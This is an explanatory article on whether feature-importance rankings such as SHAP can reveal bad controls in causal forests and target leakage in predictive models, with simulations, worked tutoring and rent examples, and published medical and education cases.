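A ranking from one model shows only part of this product. An outcome model's ranking reflects a variable's link with the outcome but little of its link with the treatment. With a ratio of 1, a control that explained just 1 per cent of the outcome's remaining variance and 80 per cent of the treatment's would shift the estimate by 0.2, as much as chess does, while one that explained 80 per cent of the outcome's and none of the treatment's would not shift it. The ten extra predictors of exam marks are of the second kind, which is why they can outrank chess without causing bias.

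A control's link with the treatment can also add more bias than its link with the outcome. The outcome part cannot exceed 1, but the treatment part is 1 when a control explains half of the treatment's variance, 9 when it explains 90 per cent and 99 when it explains 99 per cent. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) likewise finds that a variable's link with the treatment matters more to this kind of bias than its link with the outcome, although analysts measure the link with the treatment less often.

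Cinelli and Hazlett also describe a simpler version of the formula as a control's "impact times its imbalance". Impact is the control's coefficient in the outcome model, and imbalance is the average difference in the control between people whose treatment differs by one unit.

*sensemakr*, by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, describes a survey of 1,276 people who were in their villages in Darfur during an attack. The survey was used to study whether being injured made people more or less willing to make peace. Injury was associated with a score 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. A critic might object that attacks hit the centre of a village hardest and that people there held different views. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to be associated with a peace score about 0.4 higher to explain away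 the whole result. The critic would need both numbers to judge how serious the objection is.

The formula gives the size of the shift but cannot show whether the estimate moved closer to the truth. A shift of 0.2 could come from a bad control introducing bias or a good one removing it.

### Whether a forest has to split on the variable

Rehill and Biddle base their prediction on the premise that a forest must split on a variable before the variable can cause substantial bias. The premise is sound, because the chess club could not affect the estimate if no tree in any of the models split on it.

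However, the usual split count covers only the heterogeneity model, and the splits that cause the bias can all lie in the nuisance models.

The tutoring examples show how this happens. Suppose that all the noise terms and unobserved causes are normally distributed and that the nuisance models fit perfectly. The estimated effect of tutoring is then the same for every pupil: 0 if the nuisance models adjust for the teacher's rating, 0.8 if they adjust for chess, and 1.20 if they adjust for closeness. The heterogeneity model has no differences between pupils to detect, so the bad control is no more likely to rank high in it than an irrelevant variable.

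SHAP values for the heterogeneity model have the same limitation, because they explain only differences from the average estimated effect. If a bad control lowers everyone's estimate by 0.2, it lowers the average by 0.2 as well, so the bias cannot appear in the SHAP values.

Rehill and Biddle's prediction can still hold for the heterogeneity model if the bias varies with the value of the bad control. Suppose tutoring has no effect on whether pupils pass an exam. Of 400 pupils, 100 had tutoring and passed, 100 had tutoring and failed, 100 passed without tutoring and 100 failed without it. The school awards prizes partly for effort and partly for results. It gives prizes to 80 of the pupils who had tutoring and passed, and to 20 pupils in each of the other three groups.

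Among the 140 prize winners, 80 per cent of the tutored pupils and 50 per cent of the others passed. Among the 260 pupils without a prize, 20 per cent of the tutored pupils and 50 per cent of the others passed. An analyst who controls for the prize would conclude that tutoring raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points for winners and lowers it by 30 points for everyone else. A heterogeneity model would split on the prize repeatedly and rank it first. Anyone who knew that the school awards prizes after the exam could then see that controlling for the prize was a mistake.

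Whether an analyst would notice a bad control in a causal forest thus depends on the form of the bias as well as its size. Errors in the nuisance models could also push a bad control up the heterogeneity ranking, but an analyst can't rely on this happening. Bénard and Josse found that such errors raised the ranking of variables that influenced only the outcome.

One remedy is to rank the variables in the nuisance models as well. Rehill and Biddle mention in their preprint that SHAP could provide information about these models, but they see little need to understand how the models make their predictions. They care about whether the models remove confounding, and they recommend checking this with placebo tests and similar methods.

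Checking how well the nuisance models predict would not expose a bad control either. Rehill and Biddle note in the fairness paper that colliders, mediators and M-graphs can bias the estimate while improving the fit of these models. Chess, for instance, explains a third of the variance in marks when it is the only predictor, so an analyst who chose controls by predictive accuracy would keep it.

The Australian study may include a bad control that ranks only in the middle. Rehill and Biddle treat all 34 controls in the preprint as settled before the treatment, including the age at which a person first moved out of home. But some people leave home to study, and others stay longer because they are studying, so education may well influence this variable. It ranks 16th, with 0.9 per cent of the weighted splits. Few readers would check a variable that far down, and its score does not show how heavily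 the nuisance models rely on it.

Another passage of the preprint describes a SHAP plot for a man with two children who has never married. According to the preprint, both facts lower his estimated effect. A reader who knows that people usually marry and have children after finishing their education could spot these bad controls from the plot alone. Neither the number of children nor marital status is among the 34 variables, so the passage may describe an earlier version of the model.

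### Simulations with a hundred candidate controls

Hünermund and colleagues simulated the harm that bad controls do when an algorithm chooses among many candidate controls. They studied double machine learning, the approach behind the nuisance models of a causal forest. Their version selects controls with the lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. One lasso finds variables that predict the outcome, and another finds variables that predict the treatment. An ordinary regression then estimates the treatment effect, controlling for every variable that either lasso selected.

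Each simulated dataset had 1,000 cases and 100 candidate controls. In the main design, ten controls were related to the treatment and the outcome, and the other 90 were irrelevant. The ten had links of strength 0.8 with the treatment and 0.2 with the outcome. The true treatment effect was 1. Hünermund and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations and compared the method with a simpler one that runs the lasso only for the outcome.

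When the ten variables were confounders, double machine learning had practically no bias, while the simpler method was substantially biased. When the ten were bad controls in an M-graph, like the chess club, double machine learning lost this advantage and underestimated the effect by 0.120, compared with 0.119 for the simpler method.

They also simulated two kinds of mediator, and in both cases judged the method by the part of the effect that does not pass through the mediator. The bias was at most 0.001 with ordinary mediators, but −0.534 with mediators that shared an unobserved cause with the outcome. Such a mediator is also a collider, because both the treatment and the unobserved cause influence it.

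The next table shows how the bias of double machine learning changed with the number of bad controls among the 100 candidates.

| Number of bad controls | Bias in the M-graph | Bias with confounded mediators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.054 | −0.134 |
| 5 | −0.105 | −0.401 |
| 10 | −0.120 | −0.534 |
| 20 | −0.128 | −0.641 |
| 50 | −0.134 | −0.728 |

A single bad control among 100 candidates biased the estimate by 5 per cent in the M-graph and by 13 per cent with a confounded mediator. The first few bad controls caused most of the harm in the M-graph.

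Hünermund and colleagues also varied the strength of the links. In the M-graph, the bias was greatest, at −0.179, when the links with the treatment and the outcome both had a strength of 0.5. It fell to −0.120 when the strengths were 0.8 and 0.2, and to −0.126 when they were 0.2 and 0.8. This pattern would fit a bias that depends on the product of the two strengths, since two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. With confounded mediators, the bias shrank steadily from −0.534 to −0.178 as the link with the treatment weakened.

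Hünermund and colleagues did not rank the variables, but an analyst can use the number that each method selected to decide where to look. In the M-graph, double machine learning most often selected ten controls and the simpler method most often selected five. A search limited to predictors of the outcome would thus miss about half of the bad controls, while also searching for predictors of the treatment tends to find the rest. The simpler method was just as biased with five controls as double machine learning was with ten, so removing only some of the bad controls might reduce the bias very little.

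The simulations use linear relationships, and a forest could behave differently. Hünermund and colleagues did repeat them with boosting, another method for selecting variables, and found very similar patterns.

Hünermund and colleagues then used real data on the wage gap between men and women in the United States, from six waves of a household survey from 1981 to 2011. Blau and Kahn's original study used about 50 controls and deliberately left out marital status, because women's decisions about work and marriage may influence each other. When Hünermund and colleagues added marital status to the candidate controls, double machine learning selected it in all six waves. The estimated wage gap was on average 10.6 per cent larger than in an ordinary regression with the original controls. For the 2011 wave, the estimate rose from about 13.5 to 15 per cent.

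Nobody knows the true gap, so this result can't prove that marital status is a bad control. Hünermund and colleagues assume it is a confounded mediator, influenced by some of the same unobserved factors as wages. If they are right, the example shows that an automatic method will readily select a bad control that careful researchers had excluded.

Removing a confounded mediator does not always solve the problem. In the simulations, omitting the mediator would recover the total effect, but neither including nor omitting it would recover the direct effect, which is the part that does not pass through the mediator. For studies that compare changes over time, Caetano and colleagues likewise show that including a bad control and dropping it each work only under conditions that would mean the variable was not a bad control.

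### Good confounders rank high too

A variable near the top may also be there because the analysis needs it. Suppose that family income, C, pays for tutoring and also raises marks in other ways:

D = C + e

Y = D + C + e′

The analyst would estimate an effect of 1.5 without controlling for income, but controlling for it gives the correct answer of 1. The table compares income with the other controls, without the ten extra predictors.

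| Control | Estimate without it | Estimate with it | Score in the outcome model with tutoring | Score in the outcome nuisance model | Score in the treatment nuisance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rating | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge of the syllabus | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Chess club | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| Closeness to the centre | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
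| Family income | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Income is the only control in the table that removes bias from the estimated total effect. It scores higher than chess in all three models, and higher than the teacher's rating in both nuisance models. An analyst who dropped the variables at the top of the nuisance rankings would probably drop the confounders that the study most needs to control for. The lasso had the same weakness in Hünermund and colleagues' simulations, where double machine learning selected both confounders and bad controls.

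A closer look at the chess club shows that no cleverer use of the rankings can solve this. Imagine a different school, where chess really does improve marks and where children who play chess are more likely to get tutoring. Chess is then a genuine confounder. Suppose it has the same variance as before, and the equations are:

D = 0.33Z + noise

Y = 0.8D + 0.4Z + noise

The true effect of tutoring at this school is 0.8. If 0.33 is read as exactly one-third and the normally distributed noise is suitably sized, tutoring, marks and chess have the same variances and correlations as in the original example. The two schools would then produce statistically identical data, so in any model, each variable would have the same importance score at both schools.

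At both schools, the estimated effect is 0.8 when the analyst controls for chess and 1 when they don't. The correct answer is 1 at the first school and 0.8 at the second. To choose between the estimates, the analyst has to find out why children play chess and whether it improves their marks.

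## Variables that contain the answer

No dataset could show whether chess belonged among the controls. Target leakage in a predictive model is usually easier to establish, because it depends mainly on when and how a value entered the record. A hospital's coding staff can say whether they assign the palliative-care code before or after discharge without needing a causal theory.

Leakage is usually defined as the use of an input that would not be available at the time of the prediction. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, credits this definition to Kaufman and colleagues. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, uses a causal definition, under which an input leaks if it is derived from the outcome or caused by it, directly or indirectly. The two definitions usually identify the same variables, but they differ for the hypertension model described below.

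### How a leak differs from a bad control

A variable can be a bad control without being a leak. Knowledge of the syllabus was a bad control in the tutoring example, but a school that only wants to predict exam marks could test that knowledge a week before the exam and legitimately use the scores. The exam prize is a bad control and also a leak, because the school awards it too late to help predict the marks.

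A bad control distorts an estimated effect, whereas a leak makes a model score higher in testing than it will in use.

Whether a variable leaks the answer also depends on what the model predicts. A prescription for a blood-pressure drug is a legitimate input for predicting heart attacks over the next year, but a poor one for predicting who will develop high blood pressure, because most people who take the drug already have it.

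The way researchers assemble the data can make a harmless variable reveal the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers might follow patients who develop sepsis from admission until it begins, but follow everyone else for the whole stay. Time since admission then carries information about the outcome. So do events near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, because only the second group's records extend to discharge.

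A similar problem affected a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excluded diagnosis codes because the codes had no time stamps. A second audit then found that the previous version of the model had received each patient's total length of stay, alongside age and sex. The model was supposed to make its prediction after 48 hours, when nobody knows how long a patient will stay, and longer stays were associated with death. The researchers removed the variable and replaced all their earlier results.

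### Why a strong leak ranks high

Unlike a bad control, a leaked variable harms a model only through its link with the outcome. A leak that greatly raises the test score must change many predictions by a large amount, so its mean absolute SHAP value is high.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients die. The table shows invented data for three yes-or-no variables. Each variable is the only input to its own model, which predicts, for each patient, the death rate among patients with the same value.

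| Variable | Present among the 100 who died | Present among the 900 survivors | AUC | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative-care code, added after discharge | 90 | 9 | 0.945 | 16.0 points |
| Age over 75 | 75 | 425 | 0.639 | 5.0 points |
| Brain-death code, added after discharge | 5 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.9 points |

Of the 99 patients with the palliative-care code, 91 per cent died, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. The average prediction is 10 per cent, so the code raises the prediction by 81 percentage points for 99 patients and lowers it by 9 points for the other 901. The code's mean absolute SHAP value is 16 points, close to the maximum of 18 for a variable that matched the outcome perfectly. In a model with all three variables, the code would still dominate, because it leaves little for age to explain.

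The brain-death code is a more blatant leak, since every patient who has it died. But only five people have it, so it barely affects the average and ranks below age. Ramadan and colleagues list brain death among the codes that all but record the death a model is meant to predict. They also note that the documentation for MIMIC, the public collection of hospital records behind many such models, contains an explicit warning against predicting an admission's outcomes from that admission's codes. The warning applies to all codes, including rare ones that a ranking can miss.

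### Blood-pressure drugs in a hypertension model

In 2018, Ye and colleagues published a model that used health records to predict who would develop hypertension within the next year. It reached an AUC of 0.870 when tested on the following year's data. They discussed demographic characteristics, chronic diseases and mental illness as important predictors.

The full ranking was in an appendix, and none of those variables was near the top. Five of the six most important variables were common drugs for high blood pressure (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan). Three outside researchers pointed this out in a letter the journal published in 2021.

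They suspected that the model was finding people who already had hypertension but had no diagnosis on record. The prescription alone is enough to suggest the condition to a doctor, without a model. The corresponding author did not accept the journal's invitation to reply, and the letter gives no AUC for a model without the drugs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.870 depended on them.

Checking dates alone might not have flagged these variables, because the prescriptions could have been in the records when the model made its predictions. The problem is that many of the supposed new cases were probably people who already had hypertension. Healthy people who might develop it next year would have no such prescriptions. The causal definition handles this case better, because doctors prescribe the drugs in response to high blood pressure.

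This is the clearest success for the check that Rehill and Biddle proposed, although it concerns a predictive model. The fault was at the top of the ranking, where anyone who knew the names of the drugs could recognize it. The case also shows that a ranking alone is not enough, because this one was available for about three years before the letter appeared, and the article itself drew attention to other variables.

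The letter also uses data on COVID-19 patients to compare two models that predict admission to intensive care, one with mechanical ventilation among its inputs and one without. Ventilation usually starts after admission, so a model should not use it to predict admission. Without ventilation, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and precision, the proportion of predicted admissions that really happened, fell from 0.49 to 0.17.

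An AUC of 0.76 would not have raised suspicion, because many medical models without leaks score higher. Analysts who check for leaks only when a score seems too good would have missed this leak.

### Labels made from the inputs

Some leaks arise because researchers calculate the outcome from variables they also give to the model. In the autism research that *Label leakage unmasked* examines, a questionnaire score determines whether a person counts as a case, and the models are given the answers to that questionnaire. The models can therefore reproduce the scoring rule without learning anything else about autism.

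Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from albumin and blood creatinine. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reviews studies that use these measurements as inputs, and some of those studies rank such variables among the most important features. A kidney specialist might find that ranking reassuring because creatinine is medically relevant, which makes it harder to notice that the diagnosis has leaked into the inputs.

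Using such measurements is sometimes appropriate. *CardioMeta* (2026) compares models of diabetes, hypertension and heart disease with and without current diagnostic evidence, and all of them performed substantially better with it. The paper treats the two versions as answers to different questions. A model with the evidence recognizes a disease that doctors have already documented, while one without it has to estimate risk from other information.

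In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) audited the first release of their water-quality monitoring dataset, which combined sensor readings with simulated data from a water network. A rule assigned each row to one of three quality classes by applying thresholds to eight columns, all of which were also inputs to the models. The other 20 inputs were copies of four of those columns, altered by adding noise, rescaling or reordering the values.

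A random forest scored about 0.99 on macro-F1, where a perfect model scores 1. For each class, this measure combines the share of cases the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, then averages the results over the classes. Logistic regression scored only 0.80 because it cannot easily represent thresholds. A reader who didn't know about the rule might have concluded that water quality depends on complicated relationships that only a forest can capture.

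These were the nine most important inputs to the forest:

| Rank | Input | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Air temperature | 0.116 |
| 2 | Dissolved solids | 0.085 |
| 3 | Air temperature, rescaled copy | 0.061 |
| 4 | Air temperature, noisy copy | 0.028 |
| 5 | Dissolved solids, rescaled copy | 0.027 |
| 6 | Gas resistance | 0.022 |
| 7 | Air humidity | 0.017 |
| 8 | Dissolved solids, noisy copy | 0.016 |
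| 9 | Air temperature, reordered copy | 0.007 |

In the first line, temperature, humidity and gas resistance, together with their copies, account for about 67 per cent of the importance. This should puzzle anyone who knows about water, since all three describe the air above the container. They score so highly because the rule included them.

Neji and colleagues conclude that explanations can be used to audit a dataset. The useful clue in their results is that air temperature ranked first. They also report that four of the label-defining columns and their copies account for 99.7 per cent of the importance, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. All 28 inputs were either part of the rule that defined the label or copies of columns in it, so all the importance had to fall on leaked columns whatever the model did.

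The other four columns in the rule recorded chlorine and cloudiness at two points in the network. They also leaked the answer, but together they received only 0.3 per cent of the importance. An analyst who removed only the top-ranked variables would have left these four in.

The copies also made the ranking unstable. When the researchers filled in unknown values differently, the rescaled copy of temperature overtook dissolved solids. When they used only the real sensor readings, that copy came first and the original temperature column came third. Temperature and its copies had the largest combined share under both methods of filling in unknown values, at 50 per cent with one and 52 per cent with the other.

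The audit also found a leak that the ranking could not show. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so a random split put almost identical consecutive rows in both the training and test sets. On the current release, a forest with the eight columns scored 0.976 with a random split, but 0.341 when it trained on earlier readings and predicted later ones.

The label in that comparison still came from a rule over the inputs, so a forest that had learned the rule should have done well in any period. The low score suggests it had mostly learned which labels went with the conditions in its training data. A ranking would list the same eight columns whether the forest had learned the rule or only those associations.

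### A leak that looked like a finding

Knowledge tracing is the task of predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) builds models for this task from two datasets, dated 2009 and 2012, from the same online tutoring platform. The main model has 13 features, including the question's difficulty, the time since the last practice and the student's accuracy over the ten most recent answers.

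In the 2009 data, a question that involved more than one skill had a separate row for each skill, all with the same answer. Of the 459,208 rows with a skill label, 176,103 were repeats. If a question involved three skills, then by the third row the student's ten most recent answers already included two copies of the answer that the model was trying to predict. The feature's definition was sound, and the error came from the repeated rows.

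In the faulty data, recent accuracy had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.384 and ranked first of the 13 features. After Padi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with one row per answer, its value fell to 0.213 and it ranked fifth. These values are in log-odds, so a shift of 1.384 multiplies or divides the odds of a correct answer by about 4, and a shift of 0.213 by about 1.2.

A high rank for recent accuracy looked plausible because students who have been getting questions right tend to get the next one right. The researchers had also grouped the feature with the practice-timing features, so they reported in their first submitted manuscript that timing dominated in the 2009 data but not in the 2012 data. They used this contrast to argue that each school system should work out its own ranking, and to give advice about spaced review.

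In the rebuilt data, question difficulty ranks first in both datasets and the contrast disappears. The researchers withdrew the finding, the argument and the advice. They also moved recent accuracy into the group of features about past performance. In the 2012 data, recent accuracy correlated at 0.64 and 0.57 with two other measures of accuracy, and close to zero with the two timing features.

Testing each feature on its own gave the clearest sign of the fault. Recent accuracy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the repeated rows, but 0.674 on the first copy of each row. If the feature summarized only past answers, its AUC should have been about the same on both. In the rebuilt data, no single feature has an AUC above 0.697.

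Padi and colleagues had earlier made a separate mistake with the difficulty of each skill, which they measured by how often students answered its questions correctly. They calculated this average for each row from the skill's other rows, to exclude the row's own answer, but the result still reveals that answer. Suppose that students gave 100 answers for a skill and 70 were correct. The average of the other 99 is 69.7 per cent (69 correct) for a row with a correct answer and 70.7 per cent (70 correct) for a row with a wrong one. Within that skill, the feature takes only these two values, so the lower one always means that the answer was correct.

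A decision tree can learn this pattern exactly. The difficulty feature accounted for about 36 per cent of the total SHAP importance, while the AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63, because the model had learned to rely on a pattern that existed only in the training data. A leak can therefore lower a test score, so a dominant feature is also worth checking when a model performs unexpectedly badly. The researchers fixed the problem by calculating each row's difficulty from a different part of the training data.

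One of the remaining features, the time a student takes to answer the current question, is also unavailable at the time of prediction, because it is known only once the student has answered. Padi and colleagues kept it to study past behaviour and also fitted models without it. A leak can rank near the top even when the model would do almost as well without it. In the rebuilt 2009 data, answer time ranks third, with a SHAP value of 0.291, yet removing it lowers the AUC only from 0.786 to 0.775.

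### Two variables in heart-attack screening

Researchers often use a large American telephone survey to build models that screen people for heart attacks, and commonly report AUCs near 0.89. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, investigated where this accuracy comes from. They used the 2022 answers of 442,067 people, 5.7 per cent of whom said they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack.

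The researchers trained ten kinds of model, from logistic regression to large pretrained models. With all 39 variables, every model had an AUC between 0.8905 and 0.8933. They then removed two variables that they considered consequences of a heart diagnosis. One recorded whether the person had ever been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and the other a chest scan. Every model's AUC fell by 0.049 to 0.051.

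Without the two variables, the best and worst models differed by only 0.0045. The variables therefore mattered about eleven times as much as the choice of model. Because the leak helped all ten models almost equally, comparing the models would not have revealed it.

The loss looks larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes better. This measure summarizes what share of the people a model flags are real cases, across all thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.06. The models scored between 0.41 and 0.43 with the two variables and between 0.25 and 0.27 without them.

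Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not report where the two variables ranked, so the study is only indirect evidence about rankings. A loss of 0.05 suggests high rankings, since the models still had 37 other variables to make up for it. For comparison, removing the top-ranked feature from Padi and colleagues' 2012 data led to a loss of 0.044.

It is also debatable whether both variables are leaks. Some people learn that they have angina years before a heart attack, and a doctor could reasonably use that diagnosis to judge their risk. Others learn about it while in hospital for the attack. A survey that records only whether each event ever happened cannot separate the two groups. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could count different variables as leaks. When the team also removed a history of stroke, the AUC fell by about another 0.008.

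### How often planted leaks reach the top

We can't tell from published cases how often rankings reveal leaks, because nobody counts the leaks that readers miss. Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* by planting leaks themselves. They studied models that learn from labelled examples in a database of linked tables and then predict new cases. They put the leaking columns only in the examples, much as a hospital's past records contain codes that a current patient's record does not.

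The researchers created 20 columns that leaked the answer. Some copied the answer exactly, some were right only part of the time, and some were blank for half the rows. Fourteen were in the main table and six in linked tables. The researchers ranked all the columns by integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up a model's sensitivity to an input as the input's value moves from a blank baseline to the real one.

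When the main table contained three leaks, at least one of them ranked among the top five columns in 88 per cent of the runs. With all 20 leaks present, this happened in 94 per cent. The ranking was much less effective when the only leaks were in linked tables, where several cases could share one row and the leaking column held an average of their answers. In one task, a column that began as an exact copy of the answer agreed with it only about 65 per cent of the time once it was two tables away.

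These results support the idea that strong leaks tend to rank high. They come from applying a different attribution method from SHAP to a simpler stand-in for the final model, so the percentages may not hold in other settings. Finding one leak in the top five is also easier than finding all of them.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) describe a task with three planted leaks, where an automatic rule based on the ranking removed two. The third, an exact numerical copy of the answer, ranked sixth and stayed in. The leaks had lowered the model's macro-F1 from 0.501 to 0.435, and it was still 0.434 after the removal. The researchers suggest that similar leaks split the attribution, so each looks less important than it would alone.

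### Leaks that a ranking misses

The brain-death code shows that a leak can escape notice because it affects few people. A leak that affects everyone can also escape notice if it is spread over many columns. Suppose that a model has four legitimate predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.5, and 25 leaking columns, each with a coefficient of 0.2. All are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. If the columns are ranked by coefficient times standard deviation, the legitimate predictors take the first four places and the leaking columns take places 5 to 29. Yet the leaking columns account for half the variance of the predictions, because 4 × 0.5² and 25 × 0.2² both equal 1.

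Text can leak in this way. Upendra and colleagues recount a case from Kaufman and colleagues in which a company used archived copies of business websites to predict which businesses would become customers. Some archived pages mentioned products that the businesses bought only later. If a model treats each word as a separate variable, such a leak could be spread over hundreds of product names and related terms.

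Ordinary variables can also leak the answer in combination. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examines a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays with 11 variables from each patient's health record. All of a patient's X-rays had the same diagnoses and the same values for the 11 variables. Of the 9,821 distinct combinations of values, only 152 belonged to more than one patient.

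The combination therefore works almost like a patient number. If one of a patient's X-rays is in the training set and another is in the test set, a flexible model can recognize the patient and repeat the diagnosis. An analyst might notice a real patient number in the ranking and object, but here the ranking would contain only 11 reasonable health variables.

When the training and test sets share rows, the test score can be wrong even if every column is correct. The fault lies in how the researchers divided the rows, and a ranking of columns contains no information about that. In the knowledge-tracing data, by contrast, the repeated rows changed the values of a feature and so affected the ranking. Padi and colleagues also kept all of a student's rows on the same side of the split.

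Sharma measured how much five such mistakes raise the AUC. For each mistake, the benchmark compares a correct analysis with a faulty one across eight datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits. That gives 120 comparisons per mistake and 600 in total.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC, in points | Range over the eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing categories with average outcomes that include the test set | +2.42 | 0.01 to 9.79 |
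| Choosing features with the help of the test set's outcomes | +1.93 | 0.00 to 5.11 |
| Copying 20 per cent of the test rows into the training set | +1.52 | −0.02 to 4.82 |
| Scaling variables using the whole dataset | −0.01 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Filling in missing values using the whole dataset | −0.11 | −0.65 to 0.14 |

One point here is 0.01 of AUC. The first three mistakes either use the test set's outcomes or reuse its rows, and they clearly raised the scores. The last two use only the test set's inputs and had almost no effect on average. On some datasets the scores could rise only slightly, because the correct analysis already had an AUC near 1.

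Copied rows raised the AUC of random forests by 2.55 points but that of logistic regression by only 0.65. A forest can isolate a small group of cases and memorize their outcomes, while logistic regression has to fit one formula to all cases. An analyst might take the larger gain as a reason to prefer the more flexible model.

Sharma did not compute importance rankings, but the way each mistake works suggests what they would show. Copied rows add no column, so nothing in the ranking would look out of place. Feature selection that uses the test set's outcomes would be almost as hard to spot. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept up to 25 of the columns most strongly related to the outcome. Some noise columns pass this selection by chance, and if the selection uses all the rows, they also seem to predict the outcome in the test set. In a study of thousands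 of genes, a reader could not recognize these columns by name.

The first mistake is the most likely to show up. Sharma invented a category unrelated to the outcome and gave each of its values to about five rows. The faulty analysis replaced each value with the average outcome of its rows, so each row's own outcome made up about a fifth of its new value. Logistic regression gained 5.87 points with two rows per value and 0.61 with 50. A meaningless category near the top of a ranking ought to attract attention, but a real one, such as a postcode or a doctor's name, might seem plausible there.

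## When an expected variable is missing from the top

Rehill and Biddle treat an expected variable's absence from the top of the ranking as a possible sign of data errors. A data error can lower a variable's rank, but it often has to be large to do so, and several other things lower variables' ranks even when the data are sound.

### How far an error lowers a variable

In the earlier model of monthly rent, each square metre adds $20 and each kilometre from the centre subtracts $100. If size and distance are independent, and flats differ from the mean by an average of 10 square metres and 1.5 kilometres, the mean absolute SHAP values are $200 for size and $150 for distance, so size ranks first.

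Now suppose the sizes come from a separate file, and a faulty merge gives a random share p of the rows the size of some other flat. The analyst fits the model to the faulty data and computes the SHAP values from the same data. In the affected rows the recorded size has nothing to do with the rent, so the covariance of size and rent falls to (1 − p) of its true value. The variance of size doesn't change, because the wrong sizes belong to other flats in the same dataset. The regression coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance, so it falls to 20(1 − p). The recorded sizes still differ from the average by 10 square metres, which makes the importance of size:

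20(1 − p) × 10 = 200(1 − p)

Missing values lead to the same formula. Suppose a random share p of the sizes are missing and the software fills the gaps with the average size. The filled rows add nothing to the covariance or the variance, so both shrink by the same proportion and the coefficient stays at 20. But each filled row has a SHAP value of zero because its size is exactly average. Only the remaining (1 − p) of the rows contribute to the mean, so the importance is again 200(1 − p).

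If either error affects 10 per cent of the rows, size's attribution falls from $200 to $180, and size still ranks first. It would drop to second only if more than 25 per cent of the rows were wrong.

The size of the error needed to displace a variable therefore depends on its lead over the next one. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026) describes a random forest that predicts whether a visit to a website brings in revenue. Page value, a web-analytics measure, scores 0.383, and the next variable scores 0.088. The formula is only a rough guide here because these scores are not SHAP values from a linear model, but it suggests that about 77 per cent of the page values would have to be wrong before the variable lost first place. In the published Australian table, two codings of the mother's occupation rank third and fourth, with scores of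 0.080 and 0.076. An error in about 5 per cent of the rows could reverse them, but that change would not alarm anyone.

### Errors that do more damage

The formula holds when errors occur at random and the wrong values resemble ordinary ones. Wrong values on a different scale can distort a linear model far more. The table covers five faults in the size column, assuming sizes are normally distributed with a mean of 50 square metres.

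| Fault in the size column | Coefficient | Average deviation of recorded size | Importance of size | Rank of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 10.0 | $200 | 1 |
| 10 per cent of rows have another flat's size | $18 | 10.0 | $180 | 1 |
| 10 per cent of rows have the average size | $20 | 9.0 | $180 | 1 |
| Every size includes a random measuring error | $16 | 11.2 | $179 | 1 |
| 10 per cent of rows have a size of zero | $7.72 | 14.2 | $110 | 2 |
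| 10 per cent of rows are in square feet | $0.265 | 87.9 | $23 | 2 |

The measurement errors in the fourth row are large, with half the standard deviation of the true sizes, but they reduce the importance of size by only a tenth. Noise lowers the coefficient but also spreads out the recorded values, which partly offsets the lower coefficient. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) tested several explanation methods on decision trees trained on small synthetic datasets, and noise lowered the measured importance of both relevant variables with every method.

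Zeros and square-foot values are worse because a regression line has to pass near the extreme values. A flat of 50 square metres has about 538 square feet, so a tenth of the rows appear to be enormous flats with ordinary rents, and fitting them brings the slope close to zero. A forest would usually be affected much less, because it could separate the square-foot records with one split and then use size normally on each side. The same faulty column might therefore rank low in a regression and high in a forest.

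If every row used the same wrong unit, the ranking would not change, because the coefficient would adjust. The wrong unit matters when someone applies a cut-off. In the water-quality data of Neji and colleagues, the column for dissolved solids contains uncalibrated voltages between 0.007 and 1.196, while their table of limits classes water as excellent below 300 parts per million. An analyst who graded the column by that limit would mark every reading excellent, so the graded column would have only one value and no importance in any model.

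For a yes-or-no variable, the likely fault is swapped codes. If half the people are in each group and a random share q of the codes are swapped, the importance falls to (1 − 2q) times its true value. Swapping 10 per cent of the codes reduces the importance by 20 per cent, and swapping half of them reduces it to zero. Swapping all of them restores the full importance but reverses its sign, which a ranking does not show.

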